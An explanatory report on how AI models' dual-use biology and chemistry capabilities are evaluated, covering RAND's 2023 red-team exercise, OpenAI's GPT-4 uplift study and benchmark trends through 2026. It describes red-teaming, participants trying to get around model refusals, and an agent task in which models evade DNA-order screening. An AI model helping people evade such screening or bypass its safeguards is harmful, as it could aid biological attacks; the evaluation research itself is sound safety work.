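# How language models' abilities in biological and other dual-use planning change over time, and how often to test them

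## What the evaluations test and what their results can show

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. They can explain a scientific paper, write code or draft the steps of an experiment. Since 2023, AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers have tested whether these abilities could help someone plan a biological attack or do other serious harm. Their methods vary widely, so two tests can give opposite impressions of the same model even when both are correct.

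Knowledge or a skill is *dual-use* when it is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Much of microbiology is dual-use, and so is the search for software flaws, which defenders and attackers both need. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeats a definition from an earlier executive order. It defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model that refuses harmful requests in its released form therefore still counts if a user could easily remove the refusals.

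A *planning task* is one whose product is a plan, a protocol (the written instructions for an experiment) or another sequence of steps. It does not include physically carrying out those steps.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, while a *safeguard evaluation* tests whether refusals, filters and other controls stop it from giving harmful help. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project outline from NTI | bio, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, distinguishes between them because working controls are not evidence that the model lacks the ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested models since November 2023, therefore wants access to versions that developers have not trained to refuse, as it explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

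*Elicitation* is the work evaluators do to bring out a model's best performance. They may improve the wording of a request, let the model use a search engine, train it further on similar tasks or pick the best of several answers. They may also build a *scaffold*, which is software around the model that gives it tools or memory, or divides its work into steps. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

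*Uplift* is how much better a person performs with a model than the same person, or a similar one, performs without it. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. Several AI companies have written such thresholds into their policies.

### Knowledge, plans, help and risk

Discussions of these tests often fail to separate four questions: whether a model gives accurate information, whether it can produce a sound plan, whether it helps a person do better, and whether the risk of an attack rises. A positive answer to one question does not imply a positive answer to the next.

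A model can have all the facts a plan requires and still arrange them badly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to complete genetic engineering designs, for example because they failed to join the pieces in the correct order.

A sound plan helps only a person who asks for the right thing, notices mistakes and can follow the instructions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, observe that models keep improving on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), while their value to beginners remains unclear. Conversely, a specialist who spots and repairs the errors may benefit considerably from a plan that would fail as written.

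Risk depends on much that lies outside the model. NIST points out that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Existing controls on physical materials may affect the outcome more than the model does. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the problem to a ladder. Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, training or equipment. The model adds a few more, and the danger depends on how many are still missing. The same model may therefore make little difference for a novice with no laboratory, but much more for an organisation that already has one.

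Motive matters as well, since skill alone evidently does not make someone an attacker. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. That comparison does not cover people who have the motive but lack the skill, a case that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raises in a warning quoted in the article. Most biological evaluations also concentrate on laboratory guidance, according to Transformer, so they may miss help with the operational side of an attack.

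None of the evaluations in use measures biological risk directly. NTI | bio says that to infer a change in risk from a test, evaluators need a threat model that names the actor, the setting and the path to harm. They also need evidence that the measured ability would remove or weaken an obstacle on that path, or make the harm more severe. A model that scores higher on factual questions may add very little risk if materials or hands-on experience remain the obstacle.

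### From quick questions to laboratory trials

Automatically graded questions cost the least. Evaluators give the model multiple-choice or open-ended questions, and a program or a second language model checks the answers against a key or a marking guide from specialists. The AI Security Institute has two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, with more than 280 open-ended questions each. A model's score means little without a human baseline, because specialists, most of them with doctorates, scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A run takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report.

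The content of the questions matters as much as the score. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares three widely used question sets. WMDP's biology section has textbook-style questions about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench covers general biology work using published information. VCT, a virology test, covers the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down, and Epoch AI considers it substantially more informative about real risk than the other two. Question sets also become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many tasks in such sets no longer distinguish between models. Even a new set doesn't test planning, and its questions come from specialists, who may not ask what a real user would.

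Long written tasks, in which the evaluator gives the model a broad goal and asks for complete instructions, fill part of that gap. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, gives the harmless example of producing a petunia that resists a pesticide and does not spread the change to other plants. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with about 300 for an ordinary test question, and would take a human expert several hours to write.

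A second model then grades the answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the grader stops at the first requirement that the answer fails to meet. A plan counts as feasible if it scores 5 or above, while a lower score means it lacks something fundamental and would not work. The grader repeats the grading ten times and reports the median. It also awards partial credit, which separates a plan with one fatal gap from a plan that is poor throughout.

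Once specialists have written the marking guide, a long written task is quick and inexpensive to repeat, but the automatic grader is a weak point. When human experts checked a small sample of petunia plans that the grader had passed as feasible, they marked down more than 70% of them. Many of the disputed plans named a component only in general terms where the guide required a specific one, so part of the disagreement was about strictness rather than whether the plan would work. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, likewise call for a more rigorous study of their grader's accuracy before anyone relies on it. A text-only task also leaves out the trial and error of laboratory work.

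In agent tasks, the evaluator places the model in a scaffold, gives it access to software, databases or a simulated computer network, and lets it work through many steps alone. The score depends on the end product or on milestones along the way. In the most common cyber format, the model has to find a short piece of text hidden in a target system, which makes success easy to verify. The tasks run automatically, but a good scaffold takes time to build. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks on concentrated experiments with one of its cyber scaffolds and raised the success rate on a development set of tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Biology has fewer tests of this kind, and researchers at RAND, a US research institute, found few benchmarks that examine whether agents can choose and use specialised biological software. Agent tasks show what a model can do on a computer without human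 help, but they leave out the human user and the physical work.

In a red-team exercise, people play an adversary and try to reach a harmful goal with or without the model. The exercise requires a scenario, a group of specialists and many hours of conversation, and it usually produces an expert judgement of how far the team got. The AI Security Institute runs some exercises on well-defined steps of a scenario and others on a broad goal that testers may pursue as they like. RAND used a red-team exercise in 2023 to study biological attack planning. A limited exercise can be done in one or two weeks, and a full one can take several weeks.

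Red-team exercises take a lot of human effort, so they are narrow in scope. Evaluators usually run each scenario only once, so luck and the skill of a particular team can strongly affect the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says that these exercises also tend to test a model's safeguards along with its abilities. A poor result may therefore mean that the model refused rather than lacked the ability.

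Desk-based uplift studies measure how much a model helps people. Researchers assign participants to two groups, one with the model and one with ordinary resources such as internet search, and give both the same assignment and the same amount of time, sometimes weeks. They then compare the answers, code or plans that the groups hand in. Pencharz and colleagues call uplift studies the gold standard for measuring helpfulness, but also slow and expensive. The results apply only to people like the participants, so a study of beginners does not show how much a model helps trained biologists. A small study may also find no difference because it had too few participants to detect one.

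Laboratory trials are the most demanding evaluations for both participants and researchers. Participants carry out a procedure with real equipment, with or without the model, and researchers record which stages they complete. These trials test abilities that a written plan cannot show, especially working out why an experiment has failed. CSIS stresses that improving written protocols is not the same as completing laboratory work. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make anything dangerous, so the trials use safer substitutes, and they do not test motive, secrecy or the acquisition of materials. Their results also arrive late. In the summer of 2026, CSIS was still citing a laboratory trial that used models from the middle of 2025.

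Evaluators start with the tests that take the least effort to run. The AI Security Institute begins with automated tests and moves on to manual elicitation, red-team exercises or uplift studies when the early results look concerning or surprising. This saves time only if the automated tests flag concerns when they should, and the Institute lists whether they do among its open questions. NIST also warns that quick benchmarks may suggest dangers that more realistic tests don't confirm.

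### What a single result covers

NTI | bio defines an evaluation result as a description of how a specified system performed under a specified procedure. In practice, each result needs to be labeled with the model's name, the level of elicitation, the comparison group and the date. Without all four, a reader cannot tell whether two results conflict or describe different things.

The elicitation label is the easiest to omit. Many models have a setting for how long they reason before they answer, and changing it from "max" to "high" can alter the score, but evaluators do not always report the setting. The scaffold can also change a result substantially. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cyber test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. With another scaffold, the same model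 exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound. NTI | bio accepts a low score as some evidence of inability, provided that the test was sensitive to the ability and the elicitation was adequate. The two positions differ less in practice when the concern is misuse, because Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluators then need to consider only what human users could get the model to do. It is difficult to establish whether evaluators have tried as hard as a determined attacker would.

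An invented example illustrates the four labels. Suppose that in June an institute asks 200 people without scientific training to write a plan for breeding a disease-resistant tomato. Half of them have only web search, and 25 of these 100 write a workable plan. The other half also have Model A, and 30 of 100 succeed, a difference that chance could easily produce. The institute then repeats the study with a version of Model A that can check its own drafts against published papers, and 60 of 100 succeed. Among trained plant breeders, the same version raises the number only from 70 to 72. By December, ordinary search pages have begun to show AI-written answers, and 45 of 100 beginners succeed with search alone. Model A's lead among beginners has fallen from 35 points to 15, although the model has not changed. Its successor, Model B, would have to be tested separately.

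## The 2023 RAND red-team exercise on planning a biological attack

The earliest controlled evidence on biological attack planning comes from an exercise that RAND ran in the summer of 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest compared plans by teams that could use a language model with plans by teams that had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference. A classroom exercise earlier in 2023 had shown that chatbots could give non-scientists dual-use information, but it had no comparison group. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues note this in a review of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

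RAND's result applies only to two models from the summer of 2023. But RAND published every team's score, so readers can check how large an effect the exercise could detect.

### Teams, scenarios and scoring

The participants were 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a firm of biosecurity specialists. They worked in groups of three, which RAND calls cells, with 12 main cells and three extra ones. RAND suggested that each main cell include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Not all participants were specialists in bioterrorism.

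RAND wrote four scenarios, each specifying an attacker's aims, location, target population and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to help its political allies, and a private military company. Three main cells worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two large language models (LLMs). RAND kept the models' names confidential and calls them LLM A and LLM B. It assigned the scenarios and the type of access at random.

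The cells had seven weeks, and each member could spend at most 80 hours, for a total of up to 3,600 hours across the exercise. They could use only English-language sources and had no access to printed material or the dark web. Each cell then submitted a written attack plan, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Four experts scored the plans' biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four others scored their operational feasibility on the same scale. A score of 1 to 3 meant a plan was untenable, 4 to 6 problematic, and 7 to 9 satisfactory.

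RAND used a Delphi process, a structured way of collecting expert opinion. The judges first scored the plans on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge with the lowest score spoke first, followed by the judge with the highest, and then the others added any new points. All the judges then submitted final scores.

RAND combined the two kinds of feasibility into a *viability* score using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). Because an attack needs both parts to work, this method penalises a plan that is strong in one and weak in the other. In scenario 3, the cell with LLM A built its operational plan on incorrect biological assumptions. It scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, giving it a viability score of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

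### Plans made with and without a model

The table gives the viability scores that Mouton and colleagues published for the 12 main cells.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight plans made with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower than the four made without one (p = 0.64). Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells, and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached the satisfactory range.

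Cells with a model did 0.75 points worse than internet-only cells on the biology part of the score and 0.31 points better on the operations part. LLM A's cells matched or beat the internet-only cells on operations in every scenario and led by 0.88 points on average (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues suggest that this lead may be random variation, and they found no conclusive evidence in the chat logs that the model was responsible. The result is at most a hint that a model could help with one part of a plan without changing the overall score.

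With so few teams, one unusual cell can change the result considerably. RAND suspects that the internet-only cell in scenario 4 underperformed. The cell used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of the exercise, and its biology score was the lowest of the four internet-only cells, although the judges considered another scenario the hardest. Without scenario 4, the average deficit of the model-assisted plans grows from 0.22 to 0.57 points.

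Team composition seems to have mattered more than access to a model. The three extra cells all worked on scenario 3. Two of them, the "crimson" cells, had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The one with LLM A scored 2.12, and the one with LLM B scored 1.25, the lowest score of all 15 cells. RAND added the third, the "black" cell, after seeing the main cells struggle to get useful help from the models. Its members knew language models very well but lacked a background in biology or operational experience. They used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest score in the exercise and about four points more than the crimson cell with the same model.

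RAND had no internet-only cells with the same backgrounds as the extra cells, so the extra cells' scores cannot show whether a model helped or hindered them. The black cell also started and finished later than the others. Only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the black cell below the best main cell, though still well above the other teams in its scenario. RAND attributes the black cell's success mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature, not to the model or to skill in overcoming refusals.

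Walsh (2024) concludes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot. Such large differences between teams also make it hard to detect a modest effect from the model.

### How much help the exercise could have missed

A p-value of 0.64 means that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap of 0.22 points or more, in either direction, about 64% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 64% probability of no effect. Estimating how large an effect the exercise might have missed requires a confidence interval and an estimate of statistical power.

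The figures that follow come from a separate calculation on the 12 scores in the table, not from RAND. The variance, a measure of spread, is 0.34 for the four internet-only scores and 0.99 for the eight model-assisted scores. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gives the standard error of the difference:

√(0.34 / 4 + 0.99 / 8) ≈ 0.46 points

Dividing the difference of −0.22 by this standard error gives −0.49, the t-value that RAND published. For samples of this size, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.24 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points. The data are compatible with models having made the average plan a full point worse or three-quarters of a point better.

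Other ways to analyse the scores don't narrow the range. Comparing the cells within each scenario and averaging the four differences gives an interval of about −1.4 to +1.0. For LLM A alone, the interval is about −1.8 to +2.0.

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for at least 80%. With a standard error of 0.46, the RAND exercise would have reached 80% power only for an effect of about 1.4 points. An improvement of that size would have raised the average internet-only plan from 3.5, at the lower end of the scale, to 4.9, in the middle of the problematic range.

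RAND says that its sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0 point, but that is roughly the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant. If the real effect were 1.0 point, random variation would push the observed difference below that threshold about half the time, and the exercise would miss the effect.

RAND estimates that it would have needed ten times the sample to detect a difference as small as 0.22 points. By the same calculation, detecting it with 80% power would have taken about 400 cells. Later studies reached that scale. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used 527 red teams across four types of weapon.

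"No significant difference" therefore means that the data did not separate the effect of the models from chance, so the models may still have helped. The abstract in RAND's catalogue record keeps this distinction, stating that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The press release, as Walsh quotes it, omitted "measurably" and said that language models do not increase the risk. Walsh also considers this a possible overstatement because the exercise tested only the ability to write a plan.

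Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence tests for this situation. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then test whether the data exclude effects of that size. To claim that a model is safe, they have to show that its effect is small, and failing to find an effect isn't enough. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

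The RAND data make an average improvement of more than about 0.8 points unlikely for these teams and these two models in their released form. It is much less clear whether 0.8 points would have mattered. RAND defined a meaningful advantage in words rather than points, as useful information that an attacker could not otherwise readily obtain, and nobody has shown how points on the scale translate into danger.

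Expressing the improvement as a ratio does not solve this problem. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern. On RAND's scale, a flawless plan would score 9, only about 2.6 times the average score of the internet-only plans.

Small studies can still provide valuable information if evaluators take care not to overstate the results, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. RAND's chat logs and interviews, for example, show how the teams used the models and where they had difficulty.

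### Refusals and missing ability

The logs show that LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. Most cells using LLM A reported the same problem in interviews, especially with biology questions. One found it "hard to even use as a research assistant" and switched to Google. RAND considers these refusals a likely reason why the LLM A cells and the internet-only cells scored about the same.

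LLM A's scores therefore cannot show whether it lacked the necessary knowledge or withheld it. It may also have given correct answers that were no better than what a web search would find. The difference matters for safety because a model that withholds knowledge could reveal it if its refusals fail. RAND did not test models without safeguards or models with additional training, and it acknowledges that future versions of such models may be more capable and less restricted.

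LLM B discussed the subject more readily, but its cells still scored lower. Some of their members were positive about it. The cell in scenario 1 said it had obtained the information it needed, yet it received the lowest score of the 12 main cells. Others complained that they had to verify its inconsistent answers. RAND suggests that the cells may have accepted inaccurate information without checking it, or that checking may have taken up time they needed for the plan. It could not determine which explanation was correct.

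RAND's researchers also searched the logs for dangerous content. They found some troubling answers, which they call "unfortunate outputs", but none that appeared more harmful than information already online or gave a cell critical information with a meaningful benefit over the internet. This supports RAND's conclusion independently of the scores. But the search covered only the answers these teams received, so it cannot rule out dangerous knowledge hidden by the models' refusals.

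### RAND's conclusion and its limits

Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the language models available in the summer of 2023. This claim is stronger than the scores alone can support, and they qualify it by stating that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

RAND's researchers give three reasons, apart from the models' abilities, why the two groups may have scored alike. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers. The design of the exercise may have prevented them from developing a workable plan. Planning such an attack may be so difficult that any plan would have serious flaws. The first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous.

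Uniformly low scores also make differences between plans hard to see. Two plans can receive the same poor score for different reasons, and a model might fix one flaw without changing the overall score. Mouton and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the criteria more finely in future exercises. Walsh similarly recommends comparing why plans fail as well as how badly they score.

The exercise did not measure how far the models were from being useful. The researchers write that the task might lie "just beyond" the frontier, in which case the next generation could reach it, or it might be so complex that language models would never master it. A low score from 2023 is consistent with both possibilities. The researchers call it an open question whether their finding will last, and they advise monitoring later models regularly. They also recommend larger exercises with less variation between teams,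 which would make repeated tests more sensitive.

RAND has since published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that newer models raise the risk. Their paper is an expert perspective on other models and does not repeat the 2023 exercise, so both publications can be right.

### OpenAI's study of 100 participants

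RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) presented the exercise to newsletter readers on 25 January. Six days later, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of its model GPT-4. The study cites RAND's work as the only earlier data point on whether a model gives better access to information on creating biological threats than existing resources do.

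OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. They had up to five hours and typically needed about three.

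Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10. An accuracy score measured whether an answer contained the key steps, and a completeness score measured whether it included the necessary detail. A participant who missed a preliminary step received no accuracy points for more advanced steps in the same part of the task.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the gain for students was 0.25 points. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI cautions that the gain in completeness may partly reflect the length of the answers, since people who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find. GPT-4 did not make participants faster.

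None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely at least one is to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, a difference would need a p-value below 0.005 to count as significant.

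According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction for this reason. The correction is a standard way to guard against false alarms, but avoiding missed dangers matters more in a test meant to give early warning, as OpenAI acknowledges. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers publish both the corrected and the uncorrected values. That would be sensible here, because readers could then see that the conclusion depends on a statistical choice.

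OpenAI's study was larger than RAND's but still small. By a separate calculation, comparing groups of 25 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, before any correction. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread between participants.) The equivalent figure for RAND's study is about 1.6. OpenAI says that it could detect only very large effects, and that cost, time and the danger of spreading sensitive information kept it from recruiting more people.

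The study also dealt with refusals more directly by giving the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions, while the students used the standard version. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Some students spent considerable time trying to get around the model's safeguards. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their training, their version of the model, or both. A student group with the research version would have helped separate these explanations.

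OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It suggested that its result may differ from RAND's because of the research model, the larger sample, the scoring method and the short individual tasks, which replaced weeks of teamwork. It also listed limits that could have hidden a larger effect, including GPT-4's lack of web browsing and other tools.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the score with a model by the score without one, which gives 0.94 for RAND and 1.15 for OpenAI. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different scales. A 15% improvement in RAND's exercise would have added about 0.5 points to the internet-only average of 3.52. That increase lies within RAND's confidence interval, and an exercise of RAND's size would have failed to detect it about four times out of five.

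## How scores on biology and chemistry tests have changed since 2023

RAND and OpenAI studied people working with a model, and such studies take a long time to organise. Evaluators can test a model on its own within days and repeat the test when a new model comes out, so scores from these tests are the longest record of change since 2023. On most tests with a human baseline, models overtook the specialists between early 2024 and mid-2026. The size of the improvement is harder to establish because the questions, the tools and the treatment of refusals have all changed.

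### The AI Security Institute's results

The UK's AI Security Institute published the broadest government record in December 2025, after testing more than 30 systems over two years.

The Institute reports models' scores on its open-ended questions relative to those of human experts, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the experts in biology, or roughly 23% in absolute terms. A model first passed the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% above them, or roughly 61%. Chemistry scores were catching up quickly.

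The experts had doctorates or equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. The questions range from experiment design to the output of computational tools, so few people would know all the material well. A model that outscores the average expert on the whole set may still score lower than a specialist on questions in that specialist's own subject.

In late 2024, models first produced feasible protocols for three of the long written tasks described earlier. The Institute then confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols were feasible. These laboratory tests are stronger evidence than an automatic grade, but they covered only a few selected protocols, so they don't show how often a plan with a passing grade would work.

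Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that went wrong and ask for the cause or a remedy. A model first outperformed the experts on these in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that the Institute tested did so. The experts scored 44% in biology, and the best models' scores were almost 90% higher, at about 83%. Models did not beat the experts on questions with photographs, such as those of bacterial colonies or laboratory glassware, until mid-2025.

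Plasmid design was the main exception. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, and designing one on a computer involves finding several sequences and joining them correctly. The Institute told the model which database entries to retrieve in the easier version of the task, while in the harder version the model had to work out what it needed from a general description. Models learned to find the sequences in both versions but still struggled to complete whole designs.

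The Institute does not name the models in its charts, which plot the best score so far and so can never show a decline. The charts place each model at its original release date, although the Institute tested later versions of some models released before 2025. If those versions were better than the originals, the early scores are too high and progress was faster than the charts suggest. The Institute adds that it may underestimate the highest achievable scores, because it often could not train the models further and did not always build special scaffolds for them.

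### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) matches experts to questions more closely. SecureBio, a non-profit, built it from 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material. Test-takers must select all the correct answers from a list, so guessing rarely earns a point.

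About three dozen leading experts took portions of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. They averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, even with internet access, according to Epoch AI.

Models had passed that level by the spring of 2025. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares 27 models over three years. On the VCT's text-only questions, the best score rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists. On the full test, the leading model at the time scored 43.8%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

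Later gains were smaller. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, the highest result SecureBio had recorded. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 54% that summer, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The best score rose by about ten points in a little over a year. The remaining questions may be harder, so the slowdown does not necessarily mean that the models' knowledge of virology was growing more slowly.

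Hindustan Times reports a higher range of 55% to 61% for the latest models in 2026, which it describes as comparable to teams of top virologists. This range may be higher than SecureBio's figures because the models, questions or test settings differed. The comparison with teams is useful because a laboratory group can combine its members' knowledge, and the 22% average for individuals therefore understates what a well-staffed group could do without a model.

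SecureBio also ranks each model against the individual experts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model it tested to beat all of them on the VCT, and GPT-5.5 was the second. Experts often answered only part of the test, so each comparison covers a limited number of questions.

### RAND's automated grading

The VCT tests whether a model can recognise a correct answer. Persaud and colleagues at RAND instead tested whether models could write instructions for common laboratory techniques, and used an automatic grader to score the instructions. They chose techniques that someone could use to make harmless stand-ins for biological threats.

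GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) scored highest of 11 models in results that RAND published in June 2025. Their developers had already released more capable models by then, so the ranking was out of date when it appeared, but the grading method was still useful.

Persaud and colleagues found that models with better general reasoning also did better on the laboratory instructions. If this relationship holds, a general improvement can raise a model's biological ability even when its developer did not intend it. Human experts checked the grading, and in preliminary tests the grader's marks matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' marks matched one another's. This is more encouraging than the experts' verdict on the petunia plans described earlier, but the two studies used different tasks and marking guides. A grader that works for routine techniques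 may still mark longer plans too highly.

### ABC-Bench and other agent tasks

By 2026, evaluators had begun to test whether models could not only describe biological work but also do it on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together, writing code for a liquid-handling robot to do the joining, and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. Each model worked in a scaffold with programming tools and made ten attempts at every task. A program checked the final product and gave partial credit.

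For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They paid participants $200 per completed task, allowed up to five hours and prohibited AI assistance. They counted results from 9 to 13 people for each task.

The table gives the average scores, where 1.00 is perfect. The averages leave out any attempts that a model refused.

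| Model or group | DNA fragments | Order screening | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused over half) | refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused over half) | refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
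| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

All the models beat the median expert on the tasks for which they had a usable score. They did best on the two tasks with well-documented methods. Scores were much lower on the screening task, which had no published method to follow.

The changes between generations are less regular. Claude Sonnet's score on the robot task rose from 0.51 to 1.00 between versions 4 and 4.6, while Claude Opus's score hardly changed. On the DNA fragment task, Sonnet's score fell from 0.96 to 0.70, but version 4 refused nothing and version 4.6 refused more than half the attempts. The two averages therefore cover different sets of attempts, and the fall may have nothing to do with ability.

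Refusals can also hide an increase in ability from evaluators who can test only a model's launch version. When SecureBio tested the launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol on the screening task, it refused outright. A version without trained refusals then set a new record, although SecureBio considered its approach inconvenient for a real attacker.

The models' lead over human experts is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues turned every task into a programming problem, which favors models over most biologists. Biologists normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand, and several participants made coding errors. The researchers also suspect that early feedback would have improved the participants' later scores.

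A laboratory check supports the robot results. Liu and colleagues had an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write the robot's instructions for joining DNA from a commercial kit. A person loaded the code and returned any error messages to the model until the code ran. All three experiments produced the intended DNA, a better success rate than in the computer simulation, where the model had often submitted its work without checking it properly. In this case the simulation understated what the model could do with a little human help, though only for a routine procedure.

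Newer agent tests involve longer tasks. ABLE, also from SecureBio, has one planning task and eight steps in designing a protein with specialised biological software. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on every step it attempted but refused the highest-level planning steps. ABLE therefore measures little of the model's planning ability.

ReproBAIT measures whether a model can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. The UK AI Security Institute developed it with SecureBio because some developers withhold parts of such tools to prevent misuse. Withholding those parts offers less protection if a model can reconstruct them (UK AI Security Institute, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered on average 82% of the original tools' published performance.

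Chemistry has fewer public results. DualChem, a test of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, is too new to show a trend. The US company Scale AI released it in October 2026 with a government testing centre at NIST. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered around half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway.

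### Why the scores do not form one continuous series

A test reaches *saturation* when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. A SecureBio researcher says in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that many biology tests are already "pretty much saturated". Saturation can begin well below 100%. If 5% of the answers in a marking key are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge will score only about 95%.

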